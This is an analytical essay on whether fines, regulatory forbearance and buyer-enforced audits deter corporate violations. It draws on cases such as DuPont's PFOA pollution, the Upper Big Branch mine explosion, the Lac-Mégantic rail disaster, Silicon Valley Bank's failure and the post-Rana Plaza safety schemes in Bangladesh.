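The chemical company DuPont could afford the penalties for its pollution, and polluting may have been profitable even with them. DuPont used PFOA, a toxic chemical also known as C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales 2026; working paper 2017) uses internal documents that emerged in court to reconstruct a decision from 1984. By then, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, that it accumulated in human blood and that it had reached local drinking water. Executives considered giving up PFOA or investing in equipment to reduce emissions, but they did neither, and DuPont doubled production.

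An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to local people's health at $369 million or more, so building the incinerator was clearly worthwhile for society.

DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, including $670 million in 2017 to settle 3,500 lawsuits. Because the payments came decades later, they were worth about $100 million in 1984, discounted at that year's interest rate of 9.8 percent. Even if DuPont had foreseen all of them, the incinerator would have saved it money only if the chance of having to pay exceeded 19 percent. If the whole $1.1 billion had been due in 1984, a 2 percent chance would have been enough.

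Nearly all of this money went to settle private lawsuits. West Virginia fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997, and the EPA settled for $16.5 million in 2005 over information that DuPont had failed to disclose. Both sums together would have cost DuPont less than the incinerator, even if it had been certain to pay them immediately.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives probably put the chance of having to pay below 19 percent, because it took several unlikely events to hold DuPont to account. For example, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against DuPont, and DuPont's own lawyer had written incriminating emails. They identify four such events and calculate that if each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. That figure probably understates the risk, since DuPont could also have been caught in other ways.

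In 1991, an EPA amnesty let chemical companies report previously withheld risks without facing full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years, so many companies had evidently not been very afraid of detection. But the documents do not show how likely DuPont's executives thought detection was, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that the executives consciously decided to harm anyone.

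Delay also raises the fine needed for deterrence. If the chance of having to pay was 5 percent, the sanctions needed to be worth about $380 million in 1984, which is equivalent to about $8 billion in 2017 at the same interest rate. A long enough delay can therefore put a company in the deterrence trap even if it could easily have paid a prompt fine.

### Pollution after large fines

Stretesky, Long and Lynch (2013), in *Does Environmental Enforcement Slow the Treadmill of Production?*, compared companies' toxic releases before and after large environmental penalties, allowing for lasting differences between companies. They describe the relationship between penalties and releases as "weak at best".

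This result suggests that large fines do not reliably reduce pollution at the companies that pay them. But many toxic releases are legal, so a company could stop breaking the law without cutting its releases much. The comparison could also miss the effect of fines on other firms, which accounted for most of the benefit of fining American paper mills.

A later study by Stretesky, Lynch and colleagues (2016), *Does the modernization of environmental enforcement reduce toxic releases?*, compared total annual releases in the United States with the number of criminal prosecutions from 1988 to 2014. Releases seemed to be lower when there were more prosecutions, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the economy. With only 27 years of data, they could easily have missed a real effect.

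Repeat violations show more directly whether firms treat fines as a routine expense. *Monetary penalties and noncompliance with environmental laws* (Barrett, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) followed 37 major facilities in Michigan. Violations may have fallen slightly just after a fine, but long-term compliance changed little. Facilities that had paid more in earlier fines also had more violations.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that deterrence wears off, as it seemed to among the paper mills. But facilities with chronic problems would accumulate both fines and violations whether or not the fines had any effect. The study is consistent with firms treating fines as an expense, but it is too small to show that they do.

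### Facebook and Google

In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 order on user privacy. It was by far the largest privacy penalty at the time, but it equaled only about a month of Facebook's revenue. When news of the settlement broke, Facebook's share price rose by 1.8 percent, which added roughly $10 billion to the company's value.

Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so its share price already reflected most of the cost before the rise. The rise therefore doesn't mean that investors thought the fine was harmless. They may have been relieved that the FTC did not restrict Facebook's advertising business more severely. The settlement did add new obligations, including a privacy committee on the board and regular certifications by the chief executive. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the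 company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with this order either, which Meta disputed.

The European Union fined Google €890 million (about $1.02 billion) in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The European Commission found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and had stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. This was the largest total penalty on one company under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the biggest technology platforms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the fine equalled about one day of revenue. The Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of annual worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be about forty times this fine.

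The Commission also ordered Google to end both practices within 60 days, and for a company of this size the order probably matters more than the fine. If Google fails to comply, the Commission can add a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue for each day of delay. At Alphabet's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be around $55 million a day, and the total would pass the original fine in less than three weeks.

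Google defended both practices on the day of the fine, arguing that travellers benefit from booking links in search results and that the changes to its app store could expose users to more risk (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). The Commission acknowledged that Google had already taken some steps to address the violations. In September, Google appealed against a separate EU order to share data (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

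Appeals can take years. The European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software, and the EU's highest court upheld a slightly reduced fine only in July 2026.

### When a fine works as a price

A small fine can be worse than none. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups about doubled at those centres and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine.

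Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. They may also have worried about what the centre would do if they were often late, then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge.

The first explanation may not apply well to companies. Managers already treat many rules as costs, and they seldom have the personal relationship with a regulator that a parent has with a teacher. Fines on companies also come with an investigation, public criticism and the risk of a larger fine next time. The modest fines on American paper mills, for example, were followed by fewer violations.

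Some research suggests that weak pressure can backfire with firms too, as it may have at the American chemical plants. Earnhart and Friesen's *Certainty of Punishment* also cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement were associated with lower compliance.

The second explanation seems easier to apply to companies. A firm that has never seen a new law enforced may fear a severe penalty, then learn from a small first fine that the risk is modest. We cannot estimate how often this happens from the day-care experiment, because it involved ten centres in one city and a charge that parents could easily afford.

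### Remedies and their drawbacks

A maximum fine tied to turnover grows with the firm, but the regulator can impose a smaller fine or none. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. It had not yet fined Meta in this case, and Meta still had the right to respond. By the Commission's account, the possibility of a large fine did not stop the risk from persisting for years.

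Turnover is also a crude measure of what a firm gains. A fine of 6 percent of turnover takes a larger share of profit from a retailer with thin margins than from a software company. A young company may have little revenue but much to gain from getting ahead of its rivals, so a maximum fine based on turnover may be too low to deter it.

Larger fines also give firms more reason to hide what they know. DuPont's staff recognised early that PFOA could be a serious legal problem, and a company lawyer later held workshops on what employees should not write down. When scientists asked for money to study the chemical's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales therefore recommend rewarding employees who report pollution to the authorities. They also suggest changing how courts charge interest on damages, so that firms gain less from delay.

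Daily penalties are useful against violations that continue after the regulator finds them. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge*, a study of a Chinese pilot programme, explains that they add no deterrence before an inspection, because a firm pays the higher rate only if it fails to fix a violation. Its model predicts that large firms will install cleaner technology, while firms with several plants will move production to a plant not under penalty. Daily penalties also cannot undo harm that happens all at once, such as an explosion or the theft of dangerous data.

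An order to stop selling a product takes away the gain from the violation and does not depend on setting the right fine. But it hurts customers and employees who did nothing wrong, and a regulator may hesitate to use it against a product that many people need. Regulators in Gujarat, for example, could close polluting factories but mostly reserved this for extreme cases. If a company expects the same restraint, the threat will not deter it.

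Excluding a company from public contracts can cost it more than a fine would, but only if it sells a lot to the government. A government with few other suppliers may also harm itself by excluding the company, or make so many exceptions that the threat stops being credible.

Personal liability targets the people who make decisions, who may have little reason to worry about a fine on their employer. Coffee describes a middle manager who has a 50 percent chance of being fired for missing a profit target. Breaking the law to meet the target might bring a 40 percent chance of a corporate conviction. The company would not want to take that risk, but the manager might, because losing the job would hurt the manager much more than the company's conviction would.

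Knowledge in a large company is often spread among many people, which makes it hard to prove that any one person had criminal intent, and those responsible may have left before the harm is discovered. When PFOA began to get serious press attention in 2003, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Coffee therefore recommends prosecuting both the company and the individuals. The same evidence can serve in both cases, and the defendants have a reason to testify against each other. If only individuals faced punishment, the company would have less reason to supervise its staff.

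None of these remedies enables a firm to pay for harm that exceeds its wealth. To address this problem, Shavell (2005) considers requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. An asset minimum excludes firms that could not pay for the harm they might cause, including some whose activities would be worth the risk. Insurance makes more money available for victims, and insurers can charge less to firms that take precautions. But if insurers cannot see how careful a firm is, the firm may become less careful because the insurer will pay for an accident.

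## What happens when a regulator finds violations and does not act?

Even a large fine does not deter firms that expect the regulator not to impose it. Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's decision not to use its powers against a violation it knows about. Official inquiries described it in detail after a coal mine explosion in 2010, a rail accident in 2013 and a bank failure in 2023. Inspectors had recorded serious problems before each one.

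### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, methane ignited in Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia and set off a much larger coal dust explosion, which killed 29 miners. In the previous 18 months, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had cited 684 violations there and proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties, according to the *Executive Summary* (2012) of its internal review.

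Massey could contest each penalty before an independent commission and did not have to pay until the case ended. The full *Internal Review of MSHA's Actions at the Upper Big Branch Mine-South* (MSHA, 2012) reports that the mine's operator paid $239,907 for 353 violations during those 18 months. On the day of the explosion, nearly $1.2 million in penalties for another 366 violations was still in dispute, with some dating from 2006. The operator had paid about $680 per violation, while the disputed penalties averaged over $3,000, so it seems to have contested the larger ones.

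Other mine operators were doing the same, and the commission could not keep up.

| | 2006 | 2010, before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Violations contested, all coal mines | 9% | 31% |
| Penalty dollars contested, all coal mines | 46% | 71% |
| Penalty dollars contested, Upper Big Branch | 76% | 92% |
| Contested violations awaiting a decision, all coal mines | 2,181 | 58,157 |

Higher penalties probably caused part of this backlog. After a series of mine disasters in 2006, Congress and MSHA raised penalties, and the total that MSHA proposed for coal mines rose from about $30 million in 2006 to more than $108 million in 2010. Operators then had more to gain from an appeal. The local MSHA district had three people handling contested cases throughout, while its pending violations rose from 339 to 19,618, so the higher penalties were slower to take effect.

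MSHA also had a power that did not depend on collecting fines. If a mine showed a pattern of serious violations, the agency could put it on notice. Each serious violation found in the next 90 days would then lead to an order removing miners from the affected area until the operator fixed the problem. In December 2007, MSHA warned the operator that Upper Big Branch might have such a pattern. Inspectors were finding 11.6 serious violations per 100 inspection hours there, compared with 6.2 at underground coal mines generally. To avoid the notice, the operator had to cut this rate by 30 percent in the first three months of 2008. It cut the rate by 51 percent, and MSHA took no further action. In fiscal 2009, the mine received more citations and orders for violations the agency classed as aggravated than any other mine in the country.

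MSHA screened the mine again in 2009, but a computer error left out eight citations that would have put it back on the list. The agency's head, Joseph Main, said in an interview that the error did not affect the disaster, because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65 percent even without a warning (Insurance Journal, 2010). But few operators had much reason to fear the list. After the explosion, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) concluded in an audit that MSHA had never successfully used this power since Congress created it in 1977.

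Appeals helped keep this sanction unused. As ProPublica explains, a contested violation did not count towards a pattern until the case was over, so an operator could both delay its fine and stay below the threshold by appealing. The Inspector General also found that an operator could gain time by submitting a written improvement plan, even if the plan contained little.

MSHA left two other powers unused at Upper Big Branch. It could seek up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, such as a repeated failure to fix a known danger. Eight orders at the mine met the written criteria for review as possible flagrant violations, all because the operator had not followed its ventilation plan. The district office sent none of them to headquarters, and most of the staff interviewed later knew little about the criteria. In six cases, inspectors and their supervisors recommended investigating whether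 the mine's managers had knowingly broken the rules. The district's investigators, who were short of staff, made preliminary inquiries in one case and dropped all six.

Inspectors also missed a lot, so not all of this was forbearance. Guards announced the inspectors' arrival so that miners underground could fix or hide hazards, and the inspectors failed to recognise some of the dust accumulations that later fuelled the explosion.

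MSHA's internal review blamed the operator for the explosion and found no evidence that the agency's own failings had caused it, though it concluded that the backlog of appeals had impeded the use of stronger powers. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) was more critical of the agency. The panel pointed out that the operator could not have hidden missing roof supports or coal dust throughout the mine. It concluded that if inspectors had acted on what was visible in the preceding months, either the dust would have been harmless or the mine would have been idle. The panel believed timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

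### Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer set seven hand brakes and tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes. As the air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

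The regulator, Transport Canada, had found similar lapses at this railway before, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. In May 2009, Transport Canada sent a notice about badly secured equipment, citing cases going back to 2005, including cars in the siding at Nantes. In October 2011, its inspectors found 26 cars in another yard without proper hand brakes. In May 2012, they found that a crew had left equipment without testing the hand brakes.

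Transport Canada responded to the railway's violations in these years mostly with notices and letters. It could not impose fines itself, and Parliament only began to change this in May 2013, two months before the accident. The regulator could ask for a prosecution or order a railway to stop a dangerous practice. An order had worked at least partly in 2006, when an inspector limited trains to 10 miles per hour on about 63 miles of poor track. The railway then worked in stages to have the limit lifted, although many speed restrictions were still in place in 2013.

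Transport Canada was also supposed to check the railway's safety management system, the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks. Inspectors criticised the system in 2003, and the railway sent in a revised version later that year. When inspectors next audited it, in 2010, none of the 14 employees and managers they interviewed had ever seen its manual, which nobody had translated into French.

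The department's enforcement policy ruled out prosecution for deficiencies in a safety system a railway had put in place. The minister could order the company to correct serious deficiencies, but many inspectors in Quebec believed there was little they could do if a railway ignored its own procedures. Officials in Ontario began preparing such an order against another company in 2007. They gave up five years later, after deciding they had no authority to make a railway follow its own system.

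The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic railway usually fixed the problems inspectors found, but the same ones often reappeared at later inspections. According to the official findings, reproduced in Elizabeth May's *Backgrounder*, Transport Canada's Quebec office did not ensure that the railway analysed and corrected these recurring problems, so unsafe practices persisted. The board identified 18 causes and contributing factors, so stronger enforcement alone might not have prevented the accident.

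### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw their deposits all at once. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had been recording weaknesses for more than a year. They criticised its plans for coping with sudden withdrawals in November 2021, and they criticised its board's oversight and its risk management in May 2022. That summer they lowered its management rating and started drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to improvements. When the bank failed, the agreement was unfinished and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

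The supervisors could have issued a formal order or restricted Silicon Valley Bank's growth. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did find problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

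Part of the explanation was a change in policy. The Fed's review, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that a shift in supervisors' stance had made supervision less effective. KQED describes this as a cultural move towards less assertive policing, alongside rule changes in 2019 that spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny. Supervisors told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions.

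Bank supervisors also keep their findings confidential, so depositors and investors could not react to them. The bank therefore faced no penalty for a finding and no pressure from depositors or investors. Publishing the findings might have pushed its managers to act, but it might also have started the run earlier.

### Why regulators hold back

The three inquiries describe several of the same obstacles. Delays caused by appeals mattered most in the mining case. A Senate committee had warned in 1977, when Congress was writing the mine safety law, that penalties would work only if operators paid them reasonably soon after the violation.

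In all three cases, officials also accepted promises of improvement in place of proof. Transport Canada closed its audit findings once a railway had submitted an acceptable plan, and in 2013 it still had no procedure for following up on the findings. Mine operators could hold off a pattern notice by submitting a plan, and the Federal Reserve spent Silicon Valley Bank's last months drafting an agreement. Negotiation can fix problems faster than a court case, but only if someone checks the result.

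Regulators often could not take stronger action because the firm had not reached the required threshold. The mine stayed below its threshold by improving for three months. Canadian inspectors could act at once against an immediate threat, but a badly secured car that has not moved may not look like one, even at a railway that keeps leaving cars that way. Thresholds protect firms from arbitrary treatment, but they usually require regulators to judge violations one at a time or over a short period, even though the danger may lie in the firm's long-term record.

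Fear of the economic or political cost of acting is harder to document, because officials seldom write it down. An order to withdraw miners stops production, and a public order against a bank may alarm its depositors. The Federal Reserve's review comes close to recording such a concern when it describes pressure to reduce burdens on banks. The EPA's enforcement office was more explicit in March 2025, when it told its staff that enforcement should not shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health or the law expressly required a shutdown.

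The mining and rail inquiries put more weight on a lack of staff and training. All but one of the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had joined MSHA after 2006, and the most experienced had been there for 52 months. A firm may not be able to tell whether an agency is choosing to be lenient or lacks the staff to act.

### What firms learn from inaction

Managers who judge a regulator by its record will think a penalty less likely each time it ignores a violation it has found. Suppose a manager has seen the regulator penalise one of two violations, and so puts the chance of a penalty at 50 percent. If the regulator then ignores the next eight violations it finds, the manager's estimate falls to 10 percent, and it would take eight penalties in a row to bring the estimate back to 50 percent.

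In this example, the regulator has to penalize as many violations as it let go to restore its reputation. It could recover faster by convincing firms that its old record no longer applies. A new law, new leadership or an announced change of policy might do this, but firms are likely to wait for evidence that the change is real, so the first cases afterward matter a great deal.

MSHA first tried to recover by reducing the backlog of contested violations. In July 2010, Congress provided $18.2 million to reduce it and help pay for the investigation of the explosion. By November 2011, the agency and the commission had cut a targeted group of about 66,000 contested violations to about 15,000. Massey's new owner also agreed to drop its challenges to roughly 6,500 violations as part of a $209 million settlement.

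MSHA also gave inspectors software that alerts them when a violation may be flagrant, and it began to monitor mines after their improvement period ended. In April 2011, it used its pattern power in full for the first time, against two mines. According to MSHA, mines that received warnings in 2010 considerably reduced their violations and injuries. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since mines with an unusually bad record tend to improve anyway, and Upper Big Branch had also improved after its warning.

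### Disasters are a biased sample

Investigators studied these three firms because of disasters, so we cannot tell from the inquiries how dangerous forbearance usually is. Between 2007 and January 2012, MSHA warned 80 coal mine operators about potential patterns of violations and issued full notices to only two. Most of the mines that did not receive a notice had no explosion. Nobody held a two-year inquiry into those mines, and some may have become safer without a notice.

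Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After a train has run away, an untested hand brake stands out from the hundreds of other defects in the files, but an inspector at the time had to choose which to pursue. The inquiries are more reliable on what officials knew and did than on what would have happened if they had acted differently. A better test would measure how firms' behavior changes when a regulator relaxes enforcement for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

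### The relaxation of March 2020

Something close to this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties when the pandemic caused a company to miss routine duties such as monitoring, testing and reporting its pollution. Pollution limits still applied, and companies had to document why they could not comply. The policy ended on 31 August.

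In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), the economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson compared how air pollution changed after the announcement in counties with many plants that report toxic releases and in counties with fewer. Both groups went through the pandemic, but the policy should have mattered more where there were more plants to regulate, so the difference between the two changes is an estimate of the policy's effect. Pollution rose by 11.8 percent in the counties with more plants relative to the others.

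This evidence is stronger than the inquiries because the EPA relaxed its policy for the whole country at once, and the researchers did not choose places where something had gone wrong. The rise in pollution after the EPA promised fewer penalties also fits the paper mill results, where violations fell after fines.

But the pandemic did not affect all counties equally. If factories kept running in industrial counties while offices and roads emptied elsewhere, pollution would have risen in the industrial counties relative to the others even without the new policy. The comparison only partly rules this out. The researchers also measured air pollution in each county rather than emissions from each plant, so their main result does not show which plants polluted more or whether they broke their limits.

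The policy also weakened two parts of the compliance condition, the chance of being caught and the chance of being punished. A plant that stops measuring its emissions is less likely to be caught, and the EPA had said it would probably not punish the missing measurements. Many inspectors were also staying at home. The study therefore estimates the effect of relaxing enforcement as a whole, not of leaving known violations unpunished.

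A longer test may now be under way. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported in early 2026 that the US government had filed far fewer civil lawsuits against polluters in the first year of President Trump's second term than in President Biden's first year. The number of lawsuits doesn't show how much companies pollute, and it can fall for reasons other than weaker enforcement, such as a shift towards settlements. If deterrence depends on a regulator's recent record, as the paper mill results suggest, any effect on pollution should grow as companies notice the change.

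### The case for leniency

Forbearance can still be the right choice. Firms that expect reasonable treatment may cooperate more, and the mining case offers some support for this. In 2008, MSHA limited the informal meetings where operators could dispute a citation, because it could not keep up with requests. MSHA thinks this may have pushed more cases into formal appeals. After the disaster, it tested a return to early meetings and estimated that they could reduce contested violations by 17 percent. More negotiation at the start could therefore speed up penalties.

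Leniency may also bring out information that inspectors would never find, as the EPA's 1991 amnesty for chemical companies did. Canada's safety management systems for railways had a similar aim. They were meant to replace blaming and punishing people after accidents with looking for risks beforehand. A company that expects to be prosecuted for every weakness it records has reason to record fewer. But the Quebec office did not audit the railway's system for seven years, so its leniency brought in little information.

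A penalty can also do more harm than the violation. Closing a plant costs workers their wages, and restricting a weak bank may bring on the failure that supervisors want to prevent. The difficulty is that a regulator who considers one case at a time will tend to be too lenient. On costs and benefits alone, it should act if

**cost of acting < harm prevented at this firm + harm prevented at other firms**

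Suppose that an order to stop work in part of a mine would cost $3 million and reduce the expected harm there by $1 million. Leniency would make sense if the order affected only that mine. But if 300 other mines hear about the order and reduce their own expected harm by an average of $10,000 each, the total benefit is $4 million, which exceeds the cost. The people who would lose from the order are easy to identify and likely to complain, while nobody knows which miners at the other 300 mines it would protect.

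A regulator can keep many of the benefits of leniency by attaching conditions to it. It can suspend a penalty, give the firm a deadline to fix the problem, send someone to check, and impose the penalty automatically if the firm has failed. MSHA came close to this in 2008, when it gave Upper Big Branch a target and a deadline. But it checked only one quarter's results, and the operator could let standards slip afterwards without triggering the notice it had just avoided.

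## Can audits change firms when the consequences are commercial and not legal?

When the state enforces its rules weakly, a firm's customers sometimes do the checking instead. Large clothing brands have their suppliers audited against a code of conduct and can stop ordering from a factory that fails. This threat has changed how factories behave, but only where buyers were willing to carry it out and the audits found the real problems.

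### Audits before two disasters

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard, after an inspection overseen by the Italian auditing company RINA. The auditors had missed several glaring safety defects, according to *Figleaf for Fashion*, a brief by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups.

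The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed the following April, killing 1,134 people. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, two of the factories inside had been audited under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, the largest scheme of its kind, and the auditors had identified no safety risks.

A stronger threat of lost orders would not have helped in either case, because the buyers had no bad finding to act on. Social auditors mainly check wages, working hours and visible hazards, and they are not structural engineers. They also had little reason to look harder. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges systemic failures of corporate controlled social auditing* quotes one auditor as saying the industry goes "as far as the brands want us to go". Campaigners pick the worst cases, so we cannot infer from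 these two disasters how often such audits fail.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Soon after the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global trade unions and eight Bangladeshi ones. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Engineers inspected the brands' suppliers for fire, electrical and structural hazards and gave each factory a schedule of repairs. If a supplier still failed to take part after a series of warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it.

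The agreement was legally binding on the brands, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking it. They brought two cases in 2016, and one ended with a brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs. Factories therefore faced a commercial consequence that the brands were legally bound to impose.

Since June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has carried out the inspections. Its procedure has three stages (RMG Sustainability Council, 2022). A factory that misses a repair deadline gets a warning letter and a new deadline. If it misses that one, it must meet its buyers and agree to a repair plan with set dates. If it then breaks the plan, the council tells the buyers to stop doing business with it, names the factory on its website and asks the manufacturers' associations to withhold paperwork the factory needs to export. A factory that cannot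 afford the repairs can ask its buyers for money, and the process pauses until they settle the request.

The council often issues warnings but rarely takes the final step of cutting a factory off. By November 2025, 855 of the 1,881 factories it covered had received at least one warning, and 514 of those had since fixed the problems, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026). Three factories reached the final stage that month. Just Style reported that the original Accord had cut off 133 factories by around 2019. The pattern resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with expulsion from the market at the top.

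Factories have repaired most of the hazards. By May 2017 they had fixed, or said they had fixed, 77 percent of the problems found in the first inspections, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017* (2017). By June 2026 the figure was 87 percent. By then, inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81 percent of all 156,325 findings, including those from later visits, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The set of factories and the counting method changed between 2017 and 2026, so the figures for the two years are only roughly comparable.

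The remaining repairs tend to be difficult. By November 2025, only 655 factories had completed every repair from their first inspection, and the council blamed the delays mainly on fire alarms and sprinkler systems. Inspectors had confirmed only 13 percent of boiler repairs by June 2026, although factories reported 73 percent as done. Slow checking probably explains much of that gap, because the council began routine follow-up visits for boilers only in June 2025.

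These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how many repairs the threat caused. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, by Bossavie, Cho and Heath, compares the garment industry with other Bangladeshi industries and finds that its working conditions improved after the reforms that followed Rana Plaza. But the government changed the labour law in the same period, and the whole industry was under international scrutiny.

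A rival scheme gives a rough idea of whether the binding contract mattered. Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its 29 members also agreed to drop factories that failed to make repairs. In its final report, the Alliance said that 93 percent of repairs were complete, Just Style reported. This suggests that a joint threat to leave can work even when unions cannot enforce it. But the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its lifetime, while its members had 600 to 700 suppliers at any one time. The 93 percent figure probably leaves out the suspended factories, in which case dropping the worst performers would have raised it.

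The council that took over from the Accord may be weaker. Under the International Accord (2024), the Accord's successor agreement, manufacturers share control of the council's board with brands and unions, and the board decides by mutual consent. The Daily Star has criticised the council for having no legal power to make brands leave a factory that is not making progress. Brands that sign the International Accord are still bound to follow the council's procedure. But if none of a factory's customers has signed, the main sanction is the loss of export paperwork, which the manufacturers' own associations control.

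### A randomised test of buyers' enforcement

After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee of managers and workers, but the government did little to enforce the rule. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* tested whether buyers could enforce it instead. The experiment, run with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018, covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance enforced the rule immediately at 41 randomly chosen factories and waited until after the study at the other 43.

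In the first group of factories, the Alliance gave committee members two days of training, approved a plan of required activities and monitored the plan closely for six months. Each factory had to send proof within two or three days of each activity. A factory that repeatedly failed to do so moved closer to suspension by all 29 buyers.

A few months into the programme, 56 percent of the committees in this group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent in the other group. An index of compliance with the rule rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of safety conditions and awareness rose by about 0.16, a small improvement. Workers were more likely to use guarded machines and protective equipment. Visits to factory clinics fell by 15 to 16 percent, but this estimate is uncertain, and only 62 factories had usable records. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or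 productivity.

The gain in compliance lasted at least three or four months after the close monitoring ended, but the gain in safety shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

Well-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement. Their compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations, while the rise at poorly managed factories was only 0.08 and could be due to chance. Threats do little if a factory's managers do not know how to run a committee. The programme also did not speed up building repairs, which often needed a large investment.

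The buyers were sometimes misinformed too. Boudreau's team found that at 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme on time, the committee had never done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that it had. A couple of these factories had falsified the record.

The experiment is good evidence that buyers can enforce a law that the state neglects. It does not isolate the effect of threatening lost business, because the same factories also got the training and the monitoring. The comparison factories also faced a threat, since the Alliance could suspend them over building repairs.

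### Adding a threat to the same audit

A 2016 policy change at Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer, comes much closer to isolating the effect of the threat. Gap's auditors score each supplier every year, and a factory below a fixed score fails. Before the change, a failing factory got extra help with its violations but was no more likely to lose Gap's business than one that passed. After the change, failing factories got the same help, but the managers who placed Gap's orders also warned them that they could lose those orders. In 2017 and 2018, Gap dropped more than 40 percent of the factories that had failed twice in a row, according to the Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*.

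*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) studied audits at 1,366 factories in 33 countries, comparing factories that narrowly failed with factories that narrowly passed. The two groups had nearly the same violations, and managers could not easily aim for a score just above the passing mark because the formula covered more than 700 kinds of violation.

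Between 2010 and 2014, failing an audit had almost no effect on a factory's next score. After Gap added the threat, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made the factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass. The improvement also appeared in audits by an independent programme of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, so Gap's own auditors were not simply becoming more generous. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Distelhorst and Amengual, 2025), reports that suppliers responded most when they had many competitors or had worked with Gap for a long time.

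This is the comparison missing from the research on workplace inspections, where the fined employers were also the ones with hazards to fix. But Gap did not randomise the policy, and a new management team introduced it, so suppliers may have noticed other changes. Gap also changed its scoring system in 2015. The estimate for the short period with the new scores and no threat is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one, but the estimate for 2010 to 2014 is precise enough to rule out anything nearly that big.

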